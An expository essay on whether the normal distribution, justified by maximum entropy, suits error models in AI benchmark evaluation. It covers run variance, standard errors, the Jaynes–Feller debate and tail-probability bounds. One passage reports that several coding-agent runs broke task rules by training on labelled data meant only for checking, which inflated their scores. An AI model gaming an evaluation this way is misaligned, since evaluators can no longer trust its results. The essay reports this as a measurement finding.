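# Maximum entropy and the normal error model in AI capability evaluation

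## What a mean and a standard deviation leave open

An AI capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, such as repairing software or answering chemistry questions, and scores the results to estimate how well the model can do them. The error in this estimate is the difference between the measured value and the quantity the evaluators want to know. An error model is the probability distribution they assume for that difference. A common choice is the normal distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve fully determined by its mean (the average) and standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). One popular justification is that the normal distribution has the greatest entropy, a measure of spread, among all distributions on the real line with a given mean and standard deviation. On this view, someone who knows only those two numbers assumes the least by choosing the normal distribution.

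Suppose an evaluator reports that a model scored 62% on a benchmark of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 4 points over ten repetitions. Published results take a similar form. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Devstral-2, a coding model, had a mean score of 63.5% over ten runs of the same 500 software-repair tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points and scores ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, reports a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for one system over three repetitions. A reader of the 62% report can't work out from the mean and standard deviation alone how likely the next score is to fall below 50%, or how confident to be that the model's ability exceeds some threshold.

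### Items, runs and elicitation

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A run is one complete pass of a model through a benchmark or a task. Runs of the same model differ because language models usually choose each word, or fragment of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each model on every benchmark, with identical prompts and settings except for the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws). Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs, but on one benchmark the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

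A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero a model should always take its top candidate. But Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.8 points between runs at temperature zero. They point to rounding in computer arithmetic and the batching of requests on servers as likely causes.

Elicitation is the prompt, tools, surrounding software and sampling budget that evaluators use to draw a capability out of a model. When repeated runs share the same elicitation, their standard deviation doesn't show how much the score would change under a different one. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 on the same tasks inside a different software package, its mean score fell from 63.5% to 34.9%, a drop about 26 times the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation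 and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, warns in its best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without effective elicitation evaluators may seriously misjudge what a model can do.

The number of runs also limits how many standard deviations a score can lie from the mean. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents speed up existing programs, gives the agent Hy4-Preview a mean of 35.84% and a standard deviation of 3.87 points, based on three scores of 34.61, 32.74 and 40.18. In any set of n numbers, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, which is about 1.15 for three runs and 2.85 for ten. A short series of runs therefore cannot contain a score five of its own standard deviations from the mean, even if the model might produce one on other occasions. Any probability a reader assigns to such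 a score comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Different shapes with the same two numbers

A few terms help to describe a distribution's shape. The probability density f(x) of a continuous quantity is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The tails are the regions far from the mean on either side. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so distant values count heavily. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The support is the set of values that a quantity can take. For a percentage score on 100 pass-or-fail items, the support is the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, while the support of a normal distribution is the whole real line.

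Each of these distributions of run scores has a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Distribution of run scores | Chance that a run scores below 50% | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 58% or 66%, equally likely | 0 | 1 |
| Normal | 0.13% | 3 |
| 63% in sixteen runs out of seventeen, 46% in the other | 5.9% | 15 |

The chance of a score below 50% is more than forty times as high in the last row as under the normal model. The distribution in the last row is not heavy-tailed in the exact sense, though people often describe distributions like it that way. A quantity X has a heavy right tail if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(λx) · P(X > x) grows without bound for every rate λ > 0. The Pareto, lognormal and Student's t distributions satisfy this condition. The normal does not, because its density falls like e^(−x²/2σ²), where σ is the standard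 deviation, which is faster than any exponential. The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves back to back, lies in between. It has a kurtosis of 6 and heavier tails than the normal, but it is not heavy-tailed.

A score bounded between 0 and 100% cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, because its probability of exceeding 100% is zero. It can still have an appreciable probability of falling many standard deviations from its mean. For example, a model might score 62% or 63% in about 99 runs out of 100 and 22% in the remaining one. With the right mix of 62s and 63s, its mean is 62% and its standard deviation is 4 points, so the low score is ten standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives a score that low a probability of about 10⁻²³. A sample of ten runs would also miss the low score about nine times in ten, and the evaluator would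 then report a standard deviation of roughly half a point. The reported standard deviation is an estimate, and it can be far too small when rare events account for most of the spread.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found something similar in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. They scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so scores had to lie between 0 and 1. Among runs that followed the rules, the pairings averaged about 0.74 with standard deviations near 0.01. Five of the 312 runs broke the rules by training on labelled data that the agents could use only for checking their work. These scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, roughly four to eight standard deviations above 0.74. A normal model fitted to the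 rule-following runs predicts about 0.01 runs in 312 more than four standard deviations above the mean. The comparison is somewhat biased against the normal model because the standard deviation excludes those five runs, but including them raises the median standard deviation across the six pairings only from 0.0107 to 0.0117.

### What "normally distributed error" can describe

The phrase can refer to individual outcomes, to the average of many outcomes, or to an analyst's uncertainty about an unknown value. The same bell curve may fit one of these and be plainly wrong for another.

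Applying a normal model to individual outcomes assumes that the next result will follow a normal distribution. This cannot be true of a single pass-or-fail item, where the result is 0 or 1. The model can also fit poorly when items allow partial credit. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and neither score is close to the midpoint of 0.45. Totals over many items can vary much less. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times and found a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of only 0.94, even though 16 of its 32 test cases passed a formal check in some runs and failed it in others.

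An average has a different distribution from the individual scores it summarizes. The standard error of an estimate, such as an average, is its standard deviation over repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark items as random draws from a much larger imagined population of questions. For n independent pass-or-fail items with an average score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. For a score of 62% on 100 items in one run, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval is about 52.5% to 71.5%. This calculation uses a normal curve for the average and does not require single answers to be normally distributed.

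Even for the average, an evaluator has to decide what it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The ten-run example shows how much this matters:

- **Accuracy on the same 100 items.** Only run-to-run variation counts, so the standard error is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points.
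- **Accuracy on similar questions.** The variance of a single answer is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. If items succeed or fail independently within a run, the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.04 accounts for 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 of that. Ten runs reduce this part to 0.016. The remaining 0.0756 comes from differences between items, which repetition cannot reduce. The standard error is √((0.0756 + 0.016)/100), or about 3.0 points.

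Pooling all 1,000 answers as if they were independent would give about 1.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) measured the size of this mistake with 16 models, 99 programming problems, two prompts and five runs of each. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

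A distribution can also describe an analyst's uncertainty about a true value that may be fixed, by expressing how plausible the analyst finds each candidate value. The entropy argument applies most directly to this use. ISO/IEC's *Propagation of distributions using a Monte Carlo method* (2008), an international guide, includes the principle of maximum entropy, alongside Bayes' theorem, in its treatment of distributions for input quantities. *Best estimates and confidence limits*, a technical guide to measurement uncertainty, uses a measured value and its standard uncertainty as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and cites maximum entropy as the reason. It also notes that part of the resulting curve may fall on impossible negative values. For example, an evaluator who used this method for a failure rate estimated at 2%, with a standard uncertainty of 2 percentage points,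 would assign a 16% probability to a rate below zero.

An unlabelled error bar such as "±4" is hard to interpret because it could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its paper checklist, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), to state which one they mean and to disclose assumptions such as normal errors. It also advises against drawing symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, and against calling a two-standard-deviation bar a 96% interval without verifying that the errors are normal.

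### Entropy, and two reasons for assuming normality

Entropy is easiest to see with a coin. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy. Entropy is the average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p.

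For a continuous quantity with density f, the corresponding measure is the differential entropy:

h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Differential entropy is minus the average log density. Unlike the entropy of a coin, it can be negative. A uniform distribution of width w has a differential entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is below 1. The value also depends on the units, so writing scores as fractions instead of percentages lowers it by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Distributions can still be compared if they use the same scale. With scores in percentage points and a standard deviation of 4, a uniform distribution has a differential entropy of 2.63 nats, a Laplace distribution 2.73 and a normal distribution 2.81. The next section proves that no other density with that standard deviation has a higher differential entropy than the normal.

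The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a distribution under limited information. It selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy the stated constraints. The central limit theorem is a mathematical result that suitably scaled sums of many independent contributions with finite variance approach a normal distribution, under conditions that a later section sets out. An evaluation may meet the conditions for one but not the other. It remains to be settled whether either supports a normal error model for benchmark scores, for the spread of results across ways of eliciting a capability, and for the rates of rare failures, and how far into the tails that support extends.

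## Why the normal distribution has the greatest entropy

The normal density has the greatest differential entropy of any density with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. The proof takes a few lines. It compares the normal density with an arbitrary density that has the same μ and σ, as Jones does in *Maximum entropy distributions*, and needs only the formula for the normal density and one inequality about logarithms.

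### The proof

Call the normal density φ and the rival f. The formula for φ is

φ(x) = e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Taking the logarithm leaves a quadratic in x:

ln φ(x) = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (x − μ)²/2σ²

Now suppose that the values of x come from f, and average this expression over them. The first term is a constant, so averaging doesn't change it. In the second term, the average of (x − μ)² is the variance of f, which is σ², so the term averages to −½. With the sign reversed, the total is

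−∫ f(x) ln φ(x) dx = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy of f and φ, which is the average surprise of someone who expects values from φ when they come from f. It is the same for every f with the right mean and variance, whether f is flat, lopsided or two-humped. Since φ is one of the permitted densities, the entropy of the normal distribution is also ½ ln(2πeσ²).

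The last step shows that the entropy of f cannot exceed this cross-entropy. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = φ(x)/f(x) and averaging over f gives

∫ f ln(φ/f) dx ≤ ∫ f (φ/f − 1) dx ≤ 0

The middle integral is at most zero because the area under f is 1, and the area under φ over the same region is at most 1. Splitting the logarithm on the left and rearranging gives

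−∫ f ln f dx ≤ −∫ f ln φ dx = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

A density f with standard deviation σ reaches the maximum entropy only if it equals the normal density φ, except on a set of probability zero. The maximum is 1.419 + ln σ nats, so doubling σ adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It doesn't depend on the mean, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its spread.

This proof checks a known answer. Lagrange multipliers, constants that attach constraints to a quantity to be maximized, find the shape from scratch. The quantity here is

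−∫ f ln f dx + a(∫ f dx − 1) + b(∫ x f dx − μ) + c(∫ (x − μ)² f dx − σ²)

At a maximum, a small change in f makes no first-order difference. At every x this requires

−ln f(x) − 1 + a + bx + c(x − μ)² = 0

so f must be the exponential of a quadratic. The area under f is finite only if c is negative. The mean then forces b = 0 and the variance forces c = −1/2σ², which gives the normal density again. The exponent has a squared term because one of the constraints fixes an average square, and a constraint on the average of some other function would put that function into the exponent instead.

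### Normal, Laplace and uniform at equal variance

Rescaled to σ = 1, the three distributions compared earlier have these entropies:

| Distribution | Scale that gives σ = 1 | Differential entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | σ = 1 | ½ ln(2πe) = 1.419 nats | 3 |
| Laplace, density e^(−\|x\|/b)/2b | b = 1/√2, since the variance is 2b² | 1 + ln(2b) = 1.347 nats | 6 |
| Uniform of width w | w = √12, since the variance is w²/12 | ln w = 1.242 nats | 1.8 |

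The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance, but lower entropy. If the variance is fixed, a distribution that puts more probability far from the mean must also put more close to it. At a variance of 1, the Laplace density has a sharp peak of 0.71 at the mean, compared with 0.40 for the normal. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy is therefore not the same as choosing the one that allows most for extreme values.

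The gaps between the entropies also indicate how hard it is to tell the distributions apart. By the proof above, the normal's entropy minus that of f equals the average of ln(f/φ) over values drawn from f, which is the average evidence that one observation provides for f over the normal. If errors really follow a Laplace distribution, each observation favours the Laplace by about 0.072 nats on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which takes about 41 observations even for an analyst who already knows the mean and standard deviation. Three or ten runs of a benchmark will rarely be enough to distinguish the two distributions.

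Which distribution has the greatest entropy also depends on the constraint. Bretthorst (1999), in *The Near-Irrelevance of Sampling Frequency Distributions*, points out that it is the Laplace distribution if the average absolute error is fixed instead of the average squared error. A normal distribution with σ = 1 has an average absolute error of 0.80 and an entropy of 1.419 nats. A Laplace distribution with the same average absolute error has an entropy of 1.467 nats. Someone who knows only the rough size of the errors could express that knowledge as either constraint. Under the Laplace distribution, an error beyond ±4 has a probability of about 0.7%, roughly a hundred times its probability under the normal distribution.

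### Feller's objection and Jaynes's reply

In *The central, Gaussian or normal distribution*, chapter 7 of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes recounts two derivations of the normal distribution that do not use entropy. In 1809 Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the arithmetic mean is the maximum likelihood estimate of a location, the value that makes the observed data most probable, only if the errors are normal. In 1850 the astronomer John Herschel showed that errors in two perpendicular directions must be normal if they are independent and their joint probability does not depend on direction.

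Neither derivation shows that real errors are normally distributed. Jaynes recalls an after-dinner speech in the mid-1950s in which the probability theorist William Feller denounced the use of normal distributions for errors, arguing that the frequencies of real errors are almost never normal. Yet scientists kept using them successfully, and in 1983 the statistician George Barnard was still asking why people had managed with normality assumptions for so long.

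Jaynes replied that Feller had misunderstood what the distribution describes. Scientists almost never know the long-run frequencies of their errors, but they usually know the errors' general size. In an electronic measurement, for example, a physicist can calculate the mean square of the thermal noise from the temperature and the properties of the circuit, but seldom knows anything else about it. If the physicist fixes the first two moments (the average and the average square) and adds no other constraint, the distribution with the greatest entropy is normal. For Jaynes, this distribution represents what the physicist knows about the noise rather than the frequencies of the errors, so a histogram of errors with some other shape doesn't refute it.

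That would explain why scientists use the normal distribution, but it doesn't explain why their estimates turn out well. For this Jaynes turned to algebra. Suppose an analyst takes n measurements of a fixed quantity θ, and each measurement is yᵢ = θ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error. If the analyst assumes independent normal errors with mean zero, the plausibility of any candidate value t depends on the data only through

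Σ(yᵢ − t)² = n[(ȳ − t)² + s²]

where ȳ is the average measurement and s² is the average squared distance of the measurements from ȳ. The best estimate is ȳ, and its error is

ȳ − θ = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

This is the average of the actual errors, whatever distribution produced them. Two data sets whose errors have the same average and the same average square give the same estimate and stated accuracy.

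For example, take eight runs of a model whose true average score is 62%. In one case the scores are 58% four times and 66% four times. In another they are 62% six times, 54% once and 70% once. Both sets have an average of 62% and a standard deviation of 4 points. For either set, an analyst who assumes normal errors with σ = 4 reports 62% with a standard error of 4/√8, or about 1.4 points.

Bretthorst ran a similar demonstration on a computer. He added three kinds of noise to the same constant signal: normal noise, normal noise rounded to whole numbers, and a sine wave, which isn't random. He shifted and rescaled each one so that their averages and average squares matched. The resulting probability curves for the constant were identical, down to the numbers in the output files. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so the experiment illustrates the result but doesn't test it. Matching the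 averages by hand also removes a problem an analyst would worry about in practice, how far the average error might be from zero.

Jaynes had a further argument for why the average error tends to be small. If the analyst estimates θ by a weighted average of the measurements, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²Σwᵢ². This reaches its minimum, σ²/n, when the weights are equal, whether or not the errors are normal. Since normal errors are the ones that lead to equal weights, Jaynes concluded that assuming them gives errors the best opportunity to cancel.

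The argument compares only weighted averages with weights fixed in advance. Other estimators can do better when the errors aren't normal, as Jaynes acknowledged. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the median of a large sample has about half the variance of the mean. Jaynes answered that an analyst who doesn't know the shape of the errors has no grounds for choosing a different error law. But he also observed that the shape can be inferred from the measurements, because the difference between two measurements equals the difference between their errors. An analyst with hundreds of measurements and a sharply peaked histogram therefore has grounds for choosing a different law, but a model that assumes normal errors from the start can't use that evidence.

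### What the reply covers

Jaynes's algebra applies to estimating a location from measurements with additive errors. Bretthorst extended it to regression, where the analyst estimates the sizes of several known patterns in the data, such as a slope or an oscillation of known frequency. Again, the shape of the noise does not affect the estimates, provided that the noise overlaps with each pattern to the same extent. The stated uncertainty also stays the same if the sum of the squared data values is the same.

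None of this helps predict how often large errors occur, because the algebra only averages errors that have already happened. In the eight-run example, both sets of scores gave an estimate of 62%, but a score as low as 54% occurred once in one set and never in the other. A normal model with a standard deviation of 4 points gives such a score a probability of 2.3% whichever set the analyst saw. Jaynes's reply doesn't support reading that figure as a frequency, and Feller's objection applies to it in full.

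The evidence on frequencies favours Feller. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. If the errors were normal and the reported uncertainties correct, about 6 in 10 million pairs of measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined reported uncertainty. The actual share was 2% in medicine, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 12% in the laboratory comparisons.

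Researchers who understate their uncertainties could produce some of these disagreements even if their errors were normal, but the nuclear data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In those data, 38% of pairs differed by more than one unit, fairly close to the 32% that a normal distribution predicts, but differences beyond five units were more than 50,000 times as common as predicted. Bailey found that Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom, fitted the data much better. His fits gave between about 1.6 and 3.5 degrees of freedom for the main groups of data. At 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so there is no finite standard deviation for an entropy argument to hold fixed.

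Some of the largest disagreements came from plain mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Careful work can also produce large errors, as when Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The institute took eight years to find the faulty assumption behind it.

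Jaynes could accept all of this without giving up his principle. He allowed a different error distribution whenever an analyst has information beyond the first two moments, and Bailey's survey provides such information. But the survey does weaken Jaynes's judgement that such cases are rare. He expected the normal distribution to suffice for 95% of his analyses. That may be reasonable for estimating a central value from well-behaved data, but his own book treats data with a stray value far from the rest as a separate problem, in a later chapter called *Outliers and robustness* (2003).

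The reply also depends on the errors averaging out. If every measurement shares the same bias, averaging does not reduce it, however many measurements there are. Bailey describes a case at NIST where a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of nuclear half-lives. Repeating a measurement on the same apparatus would not have exposed the problem.

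Correlation between errors causes similar trouble. When Bretthorst maximized the entropy of all the errors in a data set together, fixing only their mean and mean square, he obtained independent normal errors. They were independent because he had not constrained their correlation, and any correlation would have lowered the entropy. Bretthorst regarded this as cautious because, in his view, distributions with lower entropy lead to more precise estimates. For an average, however, a distribution with lower entropy can lead to a less precise estimate. With 100 independent errors the standard error of the average is 0.10σ, but if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.33σ. An analyst who assumes independence because nothing is known about correlation would then report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

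### Jaynes's own caveats

Jaynes stressed that applying the standard deviation of past noise to the next measurement is an inductive step, which may or may not be justified. He advised analysts to keep only the features of past errors that they expect to recur, usually coarse ones such as the mean square, and to maximize entropy subject to those. An evaluator who finds a standard deviation of 4 points over ten runs and applies it to a run next month is assuming that the model, the software around it and the servers will behave as before.

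The standard deviation may be uncertain too. Jaynes called it "dangerous folly" to assume an arbitrary value, and recommended averaging over the plausible values, weighted by how well each fits the data. With normal errors and the usual vague starting assumptions, this gives a Student's t distribution for θ instead of a normal one. Bretthorst gives its standard deviation as s/√(n − 3). In the eight-run example this is 4/√5, or 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 when σ is known. With three runs the formula divides by zero and the standard deviation is infinite. Several of the benchmark results described earlier rest on three runs. Even an evaluator who accepts normal errors cannot use a normal distribution to describe what can be inferred about the true score from three runs alone.

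Knowing more about the errors also changes which distribution has the greatest entropy. Rounding a score to a whole percentage point, for example, cannot introduce an error of more than half a point. If errors must lie between −a and a, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the distribution with the greatest entropy still has a quadratic in its exponent, but it is zero outside those limits. It is uniform when σ is exactly a/√3 and highest at the limits when σ is larger. Jaynes thought that the normal distribution usually gives nearly the same final estimate in such cases. His claim again concerns estimates of a central value, not the chance of an error near the limit.

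Knowing how the errors arise can rule out the normal distribution. Jaynes's example is an error equal to a constant times the tangent of an unknown angle. If all angles are equally plausible, the error follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

Jaynes also mentions that an analyst could add a known fourth moment as a constraint, which puts a fourth-power term in the exponent. This gives a maximum entropy distribution if the kurtosis is below the normal value of 3. If the kurtosis is above 3 and the errors can take any value on the real line, no distribution attains the maximum. A positive coefficient on the fourth-power term would make the area under the curve infinite, and every negative coefficient gives a kurtosis below 3. The analyst can raise the kurtosis and still come as close as desired to the normal's entropy by moving a tiny amount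 of probability very far out. For example, placing 3 parts in 100 million at a distance of 100 standard deviations raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 6 but adds only 0.0003 to a variance of 1. The principle therefore gives no error model to an evaluator who knows only the mean, variance and kurtosis of the errors and has good evidence that they are more prone to extremes than the normal distribution allows.

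## What the least-committal choice guarantees, and what it says about extremes

Writers who justify the normal distribution by its entropy often call it the least committal choice. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, make this idea exact by treating the choice as a game. A forecaster announces a probability density q for some quantity. The other player, called Nature, picks the quantity's true distribution, which can be any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation. When a value x is observed, the forecaster's log loss is −ln q(x), which is large if q gave x little density. To minimize the worst-case expected loss, the forecaster should announce the maximum-entropy distribution.

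The idea goes back to Flemming Topsøe, who set out in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979) to show that a game underlies the maximum entropy principle. In the version that Grünwald and Dawid trace to this work, the forecaster designs a code that turns each outcome into a string of binary digits. A string of κ digits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−κ), so its length is the log loss in bits. The maximum-entropy distribution gives the code with the shortest expected string in the worst case.

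### The same loss whatever the true distribution

The proof works for any constraints that fix the averages of certain functions of x. For the normal distribution, these functions are x and (x − μ)². The maximum-entropy density is the exponential of a weighted sum of the functions plus a constant, so its log loss is also a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Because the constraints fix the average of each function, the expected loss is the same under every permitted distribution. For the normal forecast, it equals the cross-entropy from the previous section, ½ ln(2πeσ²).

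Suppose the forecaster instead announces a density q other than the normal density φ. The true distribution could still be normal, since the normal satisfies the constraints, and the expected loss would then be −∫ φ ln q dx. By the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, this is at least −∫ φ ln φ dx, which equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), with equality only if q and φ describe the same distribution. Any forecast of a different distribution therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss than the normal forecast.

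The run scores from the first section, with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 4 points, make a good test. This table compares a normal forecast with a Laplace forecast that has the same mean and standard deviation:

| True distribution of run scores | Expected log loss of the normal forecast | Expected log loss of the Laplace forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 58% or 66%, equally likely | 2.805 nats | 3.147 nats |
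| Normal | 2.805 nats | 2.861 nats |
| 63% in sixteen runs out of seventeen, 46% in the other | 2.805 nats | 2.398 nats |

Someone who gives the Laplace forecast assumes that most scores lie close to the mean and a few lie far away. This assumption helps in the last row and hurts in the first. The normal forecast doesn't require it, and in this sense is the least committal.

Two of the three true distributions are discrete, so they have no density. Grünwald and Dawid point out that the guarantee covers these too, provided the forecaster uses the usual formula for the normal density at every point. In their counterexample, the forecaster halves the density at the two points exactly one standard deviation from the mean. This changes no probabilities, because any single point has probability zero under a normal distribution. But if the true distribution puts all its probability on those two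 points, the expected loss rises by ln 2.

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy. They warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The guarantee also covers only expected log loss, so a forecast can meet it and still be wrong about extreme scores. In the last row of the table, the normal forecast badly understates the chance of a score below 50% (see the first section), but its expected log loss is still 2.805 nats, the same as if the forecast were exactly right.

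### From log loss to a threshold

Grünwald and Dawid extend the theory to other losses by giving each its own version of entropy, the smallest expected loss that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. This is ordinary entropy for log loss and the variance for squared error. If the mean and variance are fixed, every permitted distribution has the same entropy under squared error, and the best estimate is the mean whatever the distribution's shape. For much the same reason, Jaynes's estimates of a central value did not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

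Many decisions depend instead on the probability that a quantity exceeds a threshold, say k standard deviations above the mean. This probability is the average of a function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Unlike the normal forecast's log loss, that function isn't quadratic, so the mean and standard deviation bound the probability but don't determine it. Francesco Paolo Cantelli published the exact bound in 1928.

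Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Let Z be the distance above the mean in standard deviations, and consider the parabola

((1 + kz)/(1 + k²))²

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever z ≥ k, so its average is at least P(Z ≥ k). Since Z has mean 0 and average square 1, the average of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + k². Therefore

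P(Z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)² = 1/(1 + k²)

*Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) shows where the parabola comes from. The constraints fix the average of every quadratic function, so the method is to find the quadratic with the smallest average among those that lie on or above the threshold function everywhere.

No one can improve the bound without further assumptions, because a distribution with just two values attains it. Equality requires Z to take only values at which the parabola and the threshold function agree. They agree at z = k, where both equal 1, and at z = −1/k, where both equal 0. A mean of zero then forces these probabilities:

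- Z = k with probability 1/(1 + k²)
- Z = −1/k with probability k²/(1 + k²)

The variance is 1, as required. For the run scores with k = 5, one run in 26 scores 82% and the other 25 score 61.2%. The distribution of 63s and 46s in the table above is the same construction with k = 4 and the rare score below the mean instead of above it.

A common extra assumption is that the density rises to a single peak and then falls. Ion and colleagues proved that this assumption multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9 when k is above about 1.29. If the distribution is also symmetric, the bound is 2/(9k²) for k above about 1.15.

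| k | Normal probability of exceeding the threshold | Largest possible | Largest with a single peak | Largest with a single peak and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.009 |

These assumptions make little difference far from the mean. The bounds fall roughly in proportion to 1/k², while the normal probability falls faster than any exponential. At k = 5, a value from a symmetric distribution with a single peak can be about 31,000 times as likely to exceed the threshold as a value from a normal distribution. The single-peaked distribution that attains the fourth column's bound at k = 5 places about 95% of its probability at 0.2 standard deviations below the mean and spreads the rest evenly from there to 7.6 standard deviations above the mean.

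### Student's t distribution at equal variance

Nobody expects real errors to follow these extremal distributions. Student's t distribution is a more familiar choice, with a smooth, symmetric bell shape. With 5 degrees of freedom its tails are lighter than those Bailey fitted to most scientific measurements. Its variance is 5/3, so dividing by √(5/3) gives a distribution with unit variance and density

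f(x) = 0.490 / (1 + x²/3)³

The differential entropy of the original t distribution is 1.628 nats. Rescaling subtracts ½ ln(5/3), or 0.255 nats, which leaves 1.372. The normal distribution has 1.419, so the gap is only 0.047 nats. The probability of exceeding k standard deviations is

P(X > k) = (1/π)[u − sin u cos u (1 + ⅔ sin² u)], where u = arctan(√3/k)

This gives the following comparison:

| k | Normal | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | Ratio |
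|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0247 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00586 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.00066 | 2,300 |

The two models give nearly the same probability of a draw beyond two standard deviations, but beyond five their probabilities differ by a factor of 2,300. This barely affects the entropy, which is an average over all outcomes and so weights the tails by their small probability. If the t distribution is correct, about one draw in 750 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. On those draws, a normal forecast loses on average 14 nats more than the correct forecast. Spread over all draws, that is only about 0.019 nats per draw, and less extreme values account for the rest of the 0.047-nat difference in entropy.

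If the t distribution is correct, an analyst who starts with even odds needs about 64 draws on average to favour it by 20 to 1, by the calculation used earlier for the Laplace distribution. If no draw lies beyond five standard deviations, the average evidence falls to 0.028 nats per draw, and the analyst needs about 106 draws.

It can be harder still to rule out a heavy tail when the normal model is correct. Suppose a forecaster mixes 99.9% of a standard normal distribution with 0.1% of a standard Cauchy. The mixture is about 220 times as likely as the normal to produce a value above 5. But its density is at least 0.999 times the normal density everywhere, so its log loss on any value exceeds the normal's by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. Starting from even odds, the forecaster would therefore need at least about 3,000 values to favour the normal over the mixture by 20 to 1.

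Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a general version of this. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true distribution, as they do with log loss. Under mild conditions, for any proper scoring rule and any true distribution, a forecast with a heavier tail can have an expected score as close to the best as desired. Their proof also mixes in a small share of a distribution with a heavier tail.

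The theorem concerns the tail's behaviour in the limit. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical questions often concern less extreme features that scores can assess, such as a high quantile. An evaluator can also directly score forecasts of the probability of exceeding a stated threshold, because that probability is the average of a result that is either 0 or 1. This requires a lot of data if the probability is small.

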